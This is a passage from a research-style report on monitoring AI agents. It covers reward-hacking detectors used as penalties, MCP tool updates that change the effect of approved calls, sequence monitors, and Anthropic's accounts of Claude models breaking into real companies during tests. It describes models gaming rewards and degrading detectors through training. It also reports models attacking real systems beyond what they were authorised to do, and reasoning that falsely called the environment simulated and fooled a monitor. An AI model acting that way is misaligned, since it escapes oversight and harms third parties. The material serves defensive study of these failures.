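A developer can also use a detector to discourage hacking during training, by subtracting its score from the reward:

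$$R_{\text{new}}=R-\lambda\psi.$$

In *HackTrace*, $R$ is 1 if the program passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise, $\psi$ is the monitor's suspicion on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, a successful hack with a suspicion of 1 still earns 0.5, more than the 0 an honest failure earns. If $\lambda$ is 2, the same hack earns −1.

Without a penalty, 82–91% of the programs that passed the visible tests were hacks. Penalties of 2 and 10 reduced that share to 1–5% and raised honest passes from 5–8% of all attempts to 27–32%. Only a little over half of those honest programs also passed the hidden tests. A penalty of 0.5 had almost no effect, since 81% of the passing programs were still hacks.

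Once a detector's score is part of the reward, training optimises it like any other proxy. Pan and colleagues warned in 2022 that detectors used in training would have to withstand this. In one HackTrace experiment, the penalty came from a detector based on word frequencies. Its AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.14 within 240 training steps, and hacks again made up 46% of the passing programs in training. The initial AUROC was accurate for the programs the model wrote at the start, but it did not predict how well the detector would work after the model had trained against it. A HackTrace monitor that was not used in the training still flagged 96% of the hacks.

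In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues call the wider process evaluator–policy co-adaptation, and warn that it often stabilises an evaluator's blind spots. Wang, Joshi and colleagues expect the same problem with their reasoning-effort test if developers use it as a penalty, though they haven't tried this.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied what makes a monitor work well in training. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems, where it could hack by replacing the function that runs the tests, and penalised it whenever a realistic monitor raised an alarm. One monitor read activations and had been trained on other datasets, and another was a much larger judge model. Most training runs still ended in reward hacking.

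They also simulated monitors by randomly reversing 10% or 30% of the true labels, which gives accuracies of 90% and 70%. These matched or beat realistic monitors of equal or higher accuracy at suppressing hacking and improving the model's honest performance.

Random errors do less damage than errors that always fall on the same kind of hack. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of hack. A monitor that randomly misses 10% of each kind still catches 90% if the model switches from one kind to another. A monitor that always misses one kind and catches the rest also starts at 90%, but it catches nothing if training moves the model to the kind it misses. In Wong and colleagues' experiment, a hack received an average reward of 0.8 under the simulated monitor with 90% accuracy, while an honest attempt received about 1.25.

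Nobody can deploy these simulated monitors, because building one requires the true labels. But the comparison shows that a monitor's accuracy before training is a poor predictor of how useful it will be during training.

These results look less encouraging than HackTrace's, and the monitors' training data may explain part of the difference. HackTrace was trained on labelled hacks from the same coding environment where it was used as a penalty. Wong and colleagues trained an activation monitor on hacks from earlier runs in their own environment, and it also suppressed hacking. But a developer has no such examples of a hack that nobody has found.

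### The same detectors after the save_note update

In the save_note example, an update makes a private notes folder public while the agent carries on as before. A detector can't detect the update if nothing that it reads has changed, and that is the case for each of these methods:

- Trusted policy: if the company compares the agent with a saved copy of the version it approved, both choose every action with the same probability, so the distance is 0 at every step.
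- Stress test: there is no improved score to explain, because the count of outside calls was zero before the update and is still zero. Rewording or reformatting a note doesn't change the count.
- Reasoning effort: the agent needs as much reasoning as before to earn its reward, so the area under the curve is the same.
- Activations: the same model computes the same activations from the same text. HackTrace's monitor would have no attempted hack to find, and Beigi and colleagues' questions would get the same answers, since the model has learned nothing about the update.

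One of the six detectors in the 2025 version of the stress-test paper comes closer, because it raises an alarm when the correlation between the proxy and the true objective falls by more than 0.5. In the earlier example of four actions and one update, the correlation fell from 1 to −0.68, which would trigger the alarm. But the detector works only if someone is already measuring the true effects of the actions. With save_note, it couldn't compute a correlation, because the proxy is zero every day.

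Some updates do change what a detector reads. If save_note started returning a web address with its usual confirmation, the agent would read different text and its activations would change. A detector for any unusual activation might react to that. The monitors from Wilhelm and colleagues and from HackTrace would be less likely to, because they look for patterns learned from hacks. Further training after an update can also change an agent's behaviour. When Beigi and colleagues blocked some of the loopholes in their tests, models in training turned to the remaining ones. The save_note agent gets neither a web address nor further training.

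A detector that compares behaviour with past behaviour relies on the past behaviour still being safe, and after the update it isn't. Suppose a different agent learned of the update and prevented every leak by no longer saving the 20 private notes a day, while handling the other 980 as before. Its Hellinger distance from the approved agent would be 1 on those 20 calls and 0 on the rest, which gives a mean of 0.02 and a range of 1, the highest possible. The detector based on the range would therefore flag this agent even though it protects the notes, and would pass the agent that leaks them.

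## Updates that give an unchanged action a new effect

A language model uses a tool by writing a request, known as a tool call, which other software carries out, sometimes after a long delay. If someone updates that software in the meantime, the same call can have a different effect. Two preprints from September 2026 study such updates, one by experiment and the other by counting changes across thousands of tool servers. Other researchers have had little time to check either.

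### Between writing a call and running it

Many agents find and call outside tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A program that offers tools in this way is an MCP server, and the application that connects the model to such servers is the host. A call takes three steps:

1. The host asks the server for its list of tools. It gives the model each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a tool schema, the machine-readable list of arguments that the tool accepts.
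2. The model writes a call, which consists of a tool name and some arguments.
3. The host sends the call to a running copy of the server, which carries it out.

In *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, Geonwoo Kim and Brent ByungHoon Kang point out that an ordinary call doesn't record which description the model read or which program should run it. The protocol's version number identifies the message format, not the tool's release. The third step may come well after the second if a person has to approve the call, or if the connection drops and the host retries. In the meantime, an operator can upgrade the server or roll it back. Kim and Kang use the term schema-epoch drift for the failure in which a call written for one version runs on another, where it has a different effect on security.

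Recent changes to the protocol may make such mismatches more common. In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project announced that any request can now go to any running copy of a server, and that hosts can store and reuse tool lists. As a result, a host may get its list from one copy and send the call to another, or rely on a list that is out of date. The specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026) recommends but does not require that servers supporting change notices send one to subscribed clients when their tool list changes. The notice covers only changes to the list, so a server can change what a tool does without triggering one.

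### One call and two versions of GitHub's server

GitHub's MCP server has a tool named create_repository, which sets up a new place to store code and has an optional field named private. The documentation that GitHub (2026) published with version 1.4.0 in June states that this field "Defaults to true (private) when omitted". Under version 1.3.0, a call that omits the field creates a public repository.

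Suppose a user asks an agent to create a private repository. The model reads the tool description from version 1.4, sees that new repositories are private by default, and leaves out the visibility field. The user approves the call. Before it runs, an operator finds an unrelated fault in 1.4 and rolls back to 1.3, where new repositories are public by default. The call is still valid, so the server creates a public repository. The model made no mistake, and the call that ran is the one the user approved.

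Kim and Kang confirmed both effects on the unmodified servers, using a local program that recorded each request without creating a real repository. When the call included `private: true`, it requested a private repository under both versions. Including the parameter therefore prevents this failure, although a model that has just read that repositories are private by default has little reason to include it.

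The mismatch can also occur without a return to the old version, because both versions run at the same time during a gradual update. Kim and Kang placed two copies of each version behind a load balancer, a program that spreads requests over several copies of a service. Whenever a call written for 1.4 reached a copy of 1.3, that copy treated it as a request for a public repository. If routing were random, this would happen to a quarter of the calls that omit the field, since half of the tool lists would come from 1.4 and half of the calls based on those lists would go to 1.3. Keeping each session on a single copy removed the mismatch.

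In another test, a gateway stored the tool list from version 1.4 while a standard rolling update replaced every copy of the server with version 1.3. All the calls waiting at the time were requests for public repositories, even though the server's address and the tool's name had not changed.

Microsoft's MCP server for its Azure cloud service is a similar case. Version 2.0.0-beta.32 added an option for public network access, which is off unless the call turns it on. The previous version, beta.31, always turns public access on. Kim and Kang confirmed this difference by sending both versions the same request for a new data store under 30 different names. Stating the choice in the call is less reliable protection here than with GitHub, because the code in beta.31 doesn't use the option.

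### Same description, different program

A host could have caught the GitHub and Azure changes by saving the description that the model read, comparing it with the current one just before running the call, and stopping if the two differed. But this check fails when an update changes what a program does without changing its description.

One example is the reference MCP server for Git, the version-control program. According to the US government's vulnerability database, older releases passed some arguments to Git without checking them (NVD, *CVE-2025-68144 Detail*, 2025). A caller was supposed to name a version to compare, but if the caller wrote something like "--output=/path/to/file", Git treated it as a command option and could overwrite a file. The corrected server rejects any argument that begins with a hyphen. Kim and Kang ran an identical call of this sort on an old release and a corrected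 one, three times on each. The old release created a file and the corrected one rejected the call, although the tool's description was the same in both.

For a while, it was unclear which release fixed the flaw. The NVD entry listed 2025.12.17 as the upcoming fix, but GitLab's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), updated three days after the flaw became public, lists 2025.12.18. Kim and Kang tested the latter release.

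DBHub, a server that connects agents to databases, has a read-only mode. In Kim and Kang's tests, version 0.22.2 changed the database even in this mode, while version 0.22.6 refused the same call in all five runs. A safety proxy that only checks whether read-only mode is on would give the same result for both versions, and that result would be wrong for the older one.

| Server | Version the call was written for | Version that ran it | Expected effect | Actual effect | Did the description differ? |
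|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 1.4.0 | 1.3.0 | Private repository | Public repository | Yes |
| Azure | beta.32 | beta.31 | No public network access | Public network access | Yes |
| Git | 2025.12.18 | 2025.11.25 | Refusal | New file on the disk | No |
| DBHub | 0.22.6 | 0.22.2 | Refusal | Changed database | No |

Comparing descriptions can't reveal the Git and DBHub changes because developers write the descriptions, and nothing in the protocol makes them change when the code does. Two identical texts will pass any comparison, whether by a person, a checksum or a language model, and asking the server for a fresh list returns the same text. An attacker can exploit this. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, includes updates that add a backdoor to a server's code without changing its interface.

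The data behind a tool can change too. Kim and Kang had a small model write a call to list the tasks in an empty session of OpenClaw, another tool server. After a reconnection, the call reached a different session and returned that session's task in all three runs, even though the description and the arguments had not changed.

In all four version changes, the newer release is safer, so the danger comes from going back to an old release or from old copies that are still running. In the earlier save_note example, by contrast, the new version does the harm.

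### Twelve calls held for approval

Kim and Kang also tested whether a commercial model and its software would let a call through after its effect had changed. They built an artificial tool with an optional recipient field. In the first version, a call without a recipient was harmless. GPT-5.6 Sol, working through OpenAI's Codex software, read that version's description and left the field out. While the call waited for permission, Kim and Kang changed the default to a recipient that the original description didn't allow, and the server sent a notice that its tool list had changed.

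In tests of four update patterns, all 12 held calls had the new effect. The software kept the arguments the model had already written and sent them to the new version of the tool. In six control runs, where the tool stayed the same or changed compatibly, the calls had their original effect. Two further runs used strict checking, and both stopped without any effect.

The tool was built to show the failure, so the result of 12 out of 12 doesn't measure how often the failure happens in ordinary use. It does show that a change notice doesn't protect an existing call unless the host acts on the notice.

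Instructions to the model didn't solve the problem either, because the model doesn't control which program receives its calls. In another test, prompts led the model to state safe values explicitly, but 9 of the 16 completed calls still reached a different release from the one whose schema the model had seen. Kim and Kang also had the model reread the schema in eight trials, but this never caused the host to request a new list from the server.

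### Formation-consistent dispatch

The simplest remedy is exact pinning, in which the host records the version that a call was written for and refuses to run it on any other. This is safe, but every waiting call fails when its version goes out of service. Kim and Kang propose a more flexible system, formation-consistent dispatch. When the model writes a call, the host records:

- the description that the model read and the arguments that it wrote
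- the exact program and configuration behind that description, with a signature from the gateway that routes calls to servers
- the limits on what the call may do, such as "create a private repository named project-x on GitHub"
- optionally, one other version that may run the call if the original goes out of service.

The other version, or successor, has to qualify for the particular call. A reviewer can approve it by hand. Alternatively, an analysis program reads the successor's source code and predicts a set $S$ of effects that the call could have. If $C$ is the set of effects within the call's limits, the successor is acceptable when

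$$\text{actual effects}\subseteq S\subseteq C.$$

Software checks that $S$ lies within $C$. The assumption that $S$ covers all the relevant actual effects rests on a person's review of the analysis program. For project-x, the analysis finds that version 1.3 makes a repository public when the `private` field is missing. Public visibility is outside the call's limits, so 1.3 doesn't qualify. If the call sets `private: true`, the predicted effect is a private repository, and 1.3 qualifies.

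Before the call runs, the gateway checks the signature and whether the original program is still in service. If the program is in service, the gateway sends it the call. The successor gets the call only after the original has fully retired, meaning that the outcome of every call the original accepted is known. Immediately before the call takes effect, a last check confirms that the program and its configuration match the record.

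The set of programs allowed to run a call can shrink while the call waits, but it can't grow. In one test, three calls written for GitHub's version 1.4.0 already had 1.5.0 on record as an acceptable successor, and all three ran on 1.5.0 once 1.4.0 had retired. When the same evidence about 1.5.0 arrived only after the calls had been written, none of the three ran, although three newly written calls did. The rule applies even though 1.5.0 was equally safe both times, because someone who approved a call on one program hasn't approved it on whatever program a reviewer accepts later. Kim and Kang acknowledge that a company happy to approve any future version with acceptable effects doesn't need this rule.

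Kim and Kang's main comparison, which they planned in writing beforehand, used two calls written and approved under GitHub's version 1.4.0. One call set `private: true` and the other left the field out. Version 1.4.0 was then retired, leaving only 1.3.0 available. They repeated each call three times under four policies.

| Policy | Runs of the call that states private: true | Runs of the call that omits the field | Public repositories requested | Calls that need new approval |
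|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact pinning | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Refuse version 1.3.0 for all calls | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Accept version 1.3.0 for all calls | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Formation-consistent dispatch | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 3 |

Formation-consistent dispatch completed the three safe calls and blocked the three whose effect had changed. It was no safer than exact pinning, which also led to no public repositories, but it saved the work of writing and approving the three harmless calls again. That could matter a lot to a company with thousands of waiting calls, but one with a handful might reasonably prefer pinning, which needs no analysis of source code. The comparison also covers only two distinct calls, since repeating a call just shows that the software behaves consistently. Kim and Kang chose those two because they differ in exactly the relevant way.

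Kim and Kang also tested the analysis itself more broadly, on 32 official releases of the Git, DBHub, GitHub and Azure servers. It handled 29 without changes. The other three were DBHub releases in which developers had moved the relevant code, and the system passed them to a person. Kim and Kang picked releases around behaviour changes they wanted to study, so 29 out of 32 isn't an estimate of the success rate for software in general.

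### What someone still has to trust

The system protects calls against an attacker who controls routing, timing and the order of updates, but not against one who controls the host, the gateway, the registry of approved programs or the last check before a call takes effect. Those parts have to work correctly and keep their signing keys secret. There also has to be no way for a call to take effect without passing the last check, so whoever runs the tool has to cooperate.

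The people who register programs must be trusted at least as much. For each tool, an operator lists everything that could change what a call does, including the program file, its configuration, any feature switches and the other services it depends on. When a listed item changes, the system treats the new version as a different program. If the operator forgets an item, it can change without any alarm. The analysis programs have a similar weakness, because each covers only one path through one server's code and a limited range of arguments and effects. The formula above is only as reliable as the reviewer's judgment that nothing relevant is missing.

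In the save_note example, formation-consistent dispatch would help more than any of the reward hacking detectors. After an unannounced update, the note software would no longer match the registered program, so calls would stop until someone registered the new version. That person would at least learn that an update had happened. But if they saw the same description, assumed the tool still did the same thing and registered it, every later call would be written for and run on the new version. There would be no mismatch, so twenty private notes a day would leak as before. The leak would also continue if a separate web server had published the folder and nobody had listed that server as a dependency of save_note.

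The protection slows the system, mostly in large installations. On a single machine, recording and checking a call added less than a millisecond at the median. On a cluster of three virtual machines, it added about 10 milliseconds when calls came one at a time. With 32 calls at once, the protected cluster handled about 63% as many calls as an unprotected one.

The system's designers ran all these tests themselves, using local stand-ins for GitHub and Azure. GitHub's documentation and public vulnerability records support the central facts of the GitHub and Git cases, but the measured effects for Azure and DBHub come from Kim and Kang's tests.

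### How often MCP servers change

Four servers are too few to show how common such changes are. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) took a census of the public MCP registry, a directory where developers publish servers under fixed names. An August 2026 snapshot contained 21,643 servers, 8,900 of them with more than one version. Kraishan compared each version of those 8,900 servers with the next, 37,160 transitions in all, and found 16,627 changes of three types.

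| Type of change | What happens in the registry | Servers with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | A new package or internet address appears beside the existing ones | 21.0% |
| Breaking | A package or address disappears | 15.7% |
| Silent | The names stay the same, but a description or destination changes | 40.6% |

Some servers had changes of more than one type, and 51.1% had at least one change of any type. Among those that changed, the median time to the first change was 0 days, so a server that a user reviewed on its release day might well have changed by that evening.

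The figure for silent changes is less alarming than it sounds, because Kraishan counts every rewritten description as silent. About nine in ten of the servers with a silent change had their descriptions rewritten at some point. The percentage doesn't separate developers who corrected a spelling mistake from those who described an entirely new purpose.

A smaller but more worrying group of 370 servers (4.2%) kept the same name in the registry but moved their service to a different internet host. The protocol would not have notified users who had already installed one of these servers that their requests were now going to a different host. Kraishan thinks most moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

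Servers with silent changes also had about three times the odds of a serious security weakness in an automated scan of their code. Kraishan suspects that careless development causes both. If so, frequent changes in the registry would be a rough warning sign that is easy to check. Kraishan manually checked a sample of the scan's findings, which included all severities, and only 56% were real.

The census misses the kind of change that matters most for a waiting call. The registry has no field for a tool's definition (its description and schema), so none of its 72,606 version records contains one. The census would therefore not count a new default like GitHub's, or a wider schema that gives an agent new options, unless the developer also edited the server's general entry. Kraishan recommends that the registry keep every version of the tool definitions and that users have to consent again when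 a server moves to a different host. Stored definitions would have exposed the GitHub and Azure changes, but not the Git and DBHub changes, which altered the code and left the definitions the same.

Users also can't rely on a server's version number to show that a tool's behavior has changed. *ProbeID* (2026) sent the same test calls to 16 servers over 77 days and found that seven tools' answers changed while every recorded server version stayed the same.

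## New options, tools and connections that make an approved action unsafe

In the GitHub and Azure cases, an update gave an existing call a new effect. An update can also make an agent more dangerous by adding new calls, without changing any existing ones. Whether an old approval still makes sense then depends on what else the agent can now do.

### A new argument on an approved tool

Desktop Commander is an MCP server that lets an agent run commands on a computer. In version 0.1.34, its execute_command tool accepts a command and a time limit and rejects any other argument. Version 0.1.35 adds an optional argument named shell, which selects the interpreter, the program that runs the command. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2027) uses this update to show how an approval can become too broad.

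Suppose a company approved the tool on condition that the agent runs only commands from a list. The company wrote the list for one interpreter, and the same text may do something different in another. Once the agent can choose the interpreter, the list no longer limits what may run. Every old call still works, so a developer who tests the update for compatibility will find nothing wrong.

By their definition, an argument carries authority if its value can change what the tool acts on, where data goes, on whose behalf the tool acts or how it runs. For example, the address that receives a report carries authority, but the number of results per page doesn't.

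Let $S$ be the old schema, $S'$ the new one and $[S]$ the set of calls that $S$ accepts. The update is backward compatible if

$$[S]\subseteq[S'].$$

Let $K$ be the arguments that carry authority, and let $\pi_K[S]$ be all the combinations of values that they can take in accepted calls. An omitted argument counts as its default value or, if the schema gives no default, as $\bot$, which means that the server decides. The update doesn't widen the agent's authority if

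$$\pi_K[S']\subseteq\pi_K[S].$$

In the old version of `execute_command`, the `shell` argument could only be absent, so its set of possible values was $\{\bot\}$. In the new version, the set also contains every string, so the first inclusion holds and the second fails. Because the inclusions point in opposite directions, an update that satisfies both can't have changed the possible values of the authority-carrying arguments, provided the defaults stay the same.

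| Update | Do all old calls still work? | Does authority widen? |
|---|---|---|
| New optional argument that carries authority | Yes | Yes |
| New required argument that carries authority | No | Yes |
| Optional argument becomes required | No | No |
| New wording in the description | Yes | No |

### When the host asks again

Ameur and colleagues turn the second inclusion into a rule for the host. When a server publishes a new version of an approved tool, the host works through these steps:

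1. It suspends the tool if the server's identity has changed, or if the tool's own safety hints have become worse (for example, the server no longer marks it as read-only).
2. It keeps the approval if the schema is identical.
3. It suspends the tool if the old schema ties arguments together, because checking each argument separately is then unreliable.
4. It suspends the tool if an argument appears where the old schema allowed no others, if the new schema starts to accept undeclared arguments, if a required argument becomes optional, or if a default changes.
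5. For each remaining argument, it compares the old and new sets of allowed values, and suspends the tool unless it can confirm that the new set lies within the old one.
6. If the tool passes every check, the approval carries over to the new schema.

The host hides a suspended tool from the model until the user approves the new version, tightens the conditions for its use or refuses it.

Step 3 covers cases such as a tool that requires either an ID or a full file path. If an update drops this requirement, checking each argument separately finds nothing new, because either one could already be omitted. But now both can be omitted at once, in which case the server determines what the tool acts on.

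By default, the host treats every argument as if it carried authority, so a developer can't get a dangerous argument past the check by giving it an innocent name. A company can mark arguments as harmless to reduce the number of questions, but it might mark a dangerous one by mistake.

A series of small updates that each pass the check can't add up to more authority than the user approved, because each new set of values lies inside the one before. Ameur and colleagues proved this with a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs. But the proof assumes that the software makes each comparison correctly, and an earlier version of the rule accepted 27 of 330 widening changes without confirmation in a benchmark they generated. The fixed version accepted none of these without confirmation, but it also required confirmation for about 46% of the benchmark's harmless changes.

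### Results from 39 servers

Ameur and colleagues tried the rule on 604 releases of 39 public MCP servers, published between January 2025 and September 2026. They compared each release in the sample with the next and found 1,197 cases where an existing tool's schema had changed. In 580 of these, every old call stayed valid. But 412 of the 580 widened some argument or started to accept undeclared ones, and at least 76 added or widened an argument that carries authority, such as the one that sets a GitLab tool's target project. The count of 76 depends on the researchers' own judgment of which arguments carry authority. Two of them labelled arguments separately and agreed on 84%, and a third researcher settled the rest.

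| When the host asks the user again | Questions about existing tools | Compatible widenings accepted silently |
|---|---|---|
| Any change to the tool's definition | 2,004 | 0 |
| Any change to the input schema | 1,197 | 0 |
| Only if some old call might stop working | 617 | 412 |
| SchemaCaps | 645 | 0 |

SchemaCaps produces 645 questions, only 28 more than the compatibility rule, but at least 412 of them concern updates that the compatibility rule would let through. Unlike the compatibility rule, it skips updates that break old calls without giving the agent anything new.

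Many of the questions are probably still unnecessary, since Ameur and colleagues confirmed an authority-carrying argument in fewer than one in five of the 412 compatible updates. A user who has answered several questions about page limits may approve the shell argument without reading about it. Ameur and colleagues acknowledge this danger but haven't tested the rule on users.

The counts show that such updates exist, but they are not a good guide to how common they are, because the sample consists of official and very popular servers and the most worrying updates are concentrated in a few of them. A simple search by argument name flagged 84 compatible updates, 66 of them correctly, and 62 of the 84 came from two servers.

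In September 2026, Ameur and colleagues also surveyed eight MCP products. Six of them don't require new approval when an approved tool's schema widens, and the documentation for the other two doesn't mention such a requirement.

In a staged test, a tool's behaviour changed while its schema stayed the same, as with Git and DBHub. The attack succeeded against every rule in the comparison, including the one that prompts the user after any change to the definition. SchemaCaps also loses some accidental protection. If the save_note update had come with a reworded description, a host that prompts after any change to the definition would have paused the tool and asked the user. SchemaCaps ignores descriptions, so it would have let the notes leak without asking.

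### Signed tool definitions

In an earlier paper, *ETDI*, Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025) propose that the host ask the user to approve every new version of a tool. The provider signs each tool definition with a cryptographic key, and any change requires a new signed version. The host verifies the signature before it asks for approval. The signature shows who published the definition and that nobody altered it on the way, which comparing two schemas can't establish.

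But the host doesn't check whether a new version gives the agent more authority, so a corrected spelling mistake triggers the same question as a new shell argument. In Ameur and colleagues' sample, 807 of the 2,004 definition changes affected only a description or title.

A valid signature is also weak evidence of what the tool's code does. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a wallpaper tool whose provider secretly changes it to search the user's documents for financial information. The tool keeps its name and version number. To catch more of these changes, they suggest adding to the tool's definition a fingerprint of its API contract, the formal description of the requests that the underlying service accepts. The fingerprint changes if the contract does, but a service can behave differently under the same contract. Bhatt and colleagues published a demonstration of the system but no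 measurements of how well it works.

### Allowed steps that leak data together

Bhatt and colleagues also propose rules about the order in which an agent may use its tools, because approving each tool separately doesn't restrict how the agent combines them. Ten tools form 90 ordered pairs, and adding an eleventh requires only one more approval but creates 20 more pairs. The servers in Ameur and colleagues' sample added 907 tools, and every rule in their comparison would trigger an approval request for each tool individually.

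*SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) studies how steps that look harmless can be unsafe in combination. In its main example, an agent has to share a summary of customer feedback with a team. It reads customer records, saves them to a working file and emails the result through an outside service. A monitor that checks each action separately would probably approve all three, but the sequence leaks data if the email contains the records.

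Their monitor therefore keeps a running state with three parts:

- the most sensitive data that the agent has read so far, on a five-level scale from none to credentials
- the most powerful capability that it has used so far: reading, writing files, running code or using the network
- whether its latest action is fully, partly or not at all reversible.

This gives 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 possible states. Twelve rules assign each state a risk level: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. A state counts as violated if the agent has read sensitive data or credentials, has used the network, and has just done something irreversible. If the customer records count as sensitive, the example goes as follows.

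| Step | Most sensitive data so far | Strongest capability so far | Latest action reversible? | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the customer records | Sensitive | Reading | Yes | Mild |
| Save them to a file | Sensitive | Writing files | Yes | Mild |
| Email the summary | Sensitive | Network | No | Violated |

An agent that sends an email without having read anything stays in the "safe" state. But the state doesn't record the order of events, so an agent that emails a greeting, then reads a sensitive file, then deletes a local file also ends in the "violated" state, even though it sent no sensitive data.

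To predict violations, Dhodapkar and Pishori ran an agent on 40 simulated tasks, for 357 runs in all, and estimated how often it moves from one risk level to another. From mild, it has a 74% chance of staying there at the next step, a 13% chance of moving to elevated and a 13% chance of going straight to violated. From elevated, the chance of moving to violated is 7%. The chance that an agent at mild reaches a violation within two steps is therefore

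$$0.13+0.74\times0.13+0.13\times0.07\approx0.24.$$

It is 46% within five steps. The model also implies that every agent will commit a violation if it runs for long enough. This follows from the model's design, in which the risk level never goes down and there is no state for a finished task.

The monitor uses separate estimates for four kinds of task and raises an alarm when the predicted risk is too high. In 72 test runs, it caught 36 of 38 violations, an average of 3.7 steps in advance, and flagged 4 of 34 harmless runs. A judge model that evaluated one step at a time caught 20 violations and flagged 13 harmless runs. Showing the judge the three most recent actions raised these numbers to 22 and 16.

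The kind of task explains most of the monitor's apparent success. Violations occurred in all 100 communication runs and in 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but in only 6 of the 157 technical runs. A monitor that raised an alarm at the start of every communication or data-handling run, and never otherwise, would do about as well. It would catch 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and flag 20 of the 171 harmless runs (12%).

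The labels are also rough. Most come from rules based on which tool the agent used and how sensitive the file was, not on what the agent wrote in the email. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that some of the violations they counted may be emails from which the agent had correctly removed the private data.

Tracking a whole sequence of calls is still a good idea, because a monitor that checks each call separately can't connect the file to the email. But it works only if someone has described each tool correctly. In the save_note example, saving a private note puts the agent at the "mild" level, because the tool writes a local file. After the update, the same call sends data over the network irreversibly, so the correct level is "violated". The monitor will keep reporting "mild" until somebody corrects the tool's description.

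### Closed tests with an open connection

A connection that nobody knows about can make an approved action unsafe, just as a new tool can. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations during tests. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and find hidden text. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests.

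In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and obtained credentials and several hundred rows of data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it. In the sixth, an internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic found these six runs among the 141,006 it reviewed.

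Breaking into a machine was acceptable in these exercises only because the machine was supposed to be part of a closed test. Neither company noticed the open connection, and Anthropic concedes that careful checks before the tests would have helped reveal it. The assumption that the tests were closed was already false when they began, whereas in the save_note example an update makes a true assumption false.

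The earliest of the three incidents dates from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything either. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar complained that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

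Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, because the models had mostly described their surroundings as simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) is more critical of the models and adds a fourth incident, from January, that the first search had missed.

Anthropic tested how much the models' stated beliefs mattered by restarting them partway through the recorded runs with different evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 admit possible harm more often but hardly changed what it did, and only unambiguous proof made it stop. Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when the evidence suggested it was not authorised. The research model, which had stopped in the original run, usually continued in the reruns. Anthropic now describes the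 models' reasoning as biased and some of their behaviour as reckless, though it still believes a properly closed environment would have prevented the incidents. The cases therefore involve both a false assumption about the environment and bad behaviour by the models, which makes them weaker evidence about environment shift alone than the July account suggested.

Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three incidents from the July account. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. A model's reasoning often helps a judge to recognise a hack, but in this case it contained a false claim that the environment was simulated, which the monitor accepted.

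In a more useful search, Anthropic looked for evidence of the open connection itself. It scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. It didn't depend on what the models believed, but it worked only because the connection had left traces in the records.

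Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks its partners to verify before every evaluation that the environment is closed. It also wants prompts to use the instruction "You should not access the internet" instead of the claim "You do not have internet access". A model that finds an open connection may take the claim as evidence that the internet it sees is fake, whereas the instruction applies whether or not the connection is open. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that in a later Anthropic test, with deliberately weakened environments, stating the rules explicitly reduced the models' attempts to go beyond them.

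## Monitors that keep running without the evidence they need

A software update can change what an agent's actions do, as in the GitHub case. It can also break the monitor without changing the actions. The application keeps working, but the monitor either stops receiving the evidence it needs and raises no alarms, or raises alarms that no longer have any effect. Liao (2026), in *Monitor-Validity Failures*, confirmed 18 faults of this kind in public software for building and testing applications that use language models.

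### From an event to a block

Suppose a company wants to stop its agent from emailing customers' phone numbers. Between the email and the decision to block it, several things have to go right:

1. The framework, the software that connects the model to its tools, copies the text of the email into a field that the monitor reads.
2. If there are several versions of the text, such as the model's draft and a version that a person has edited, the monitor picks the one that will go out.
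3. A detector searches the text for phone numbers and returns a result.
4. An adapter, a short piece of code, turns the result into "allow" or "block".
5. The framework sends the email or stops it.

Tests of detectors usually cover only the third step. Let $v$ be the share of bad emails whose text reaches the detector, $d$ the share of those that the detector recognises, and $a$ the share of its matches that lead to a block. Then

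$$\text{share of bad emails stopped}=v\,d\,a.$$

If these are 80%, 90% and 75%, the company stops 54% of the bad emails, although the detector would score 90% on a benchmark. If $v$ or $a$ is zero, a better detector makes no difference.

The same gap can occur where people make the final decision. According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic records of attacks, but not how many of these records get past later filters to a human reviewer. People can also fail to act on an alarm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, and that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the July breach.

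### A match that blocked nothing

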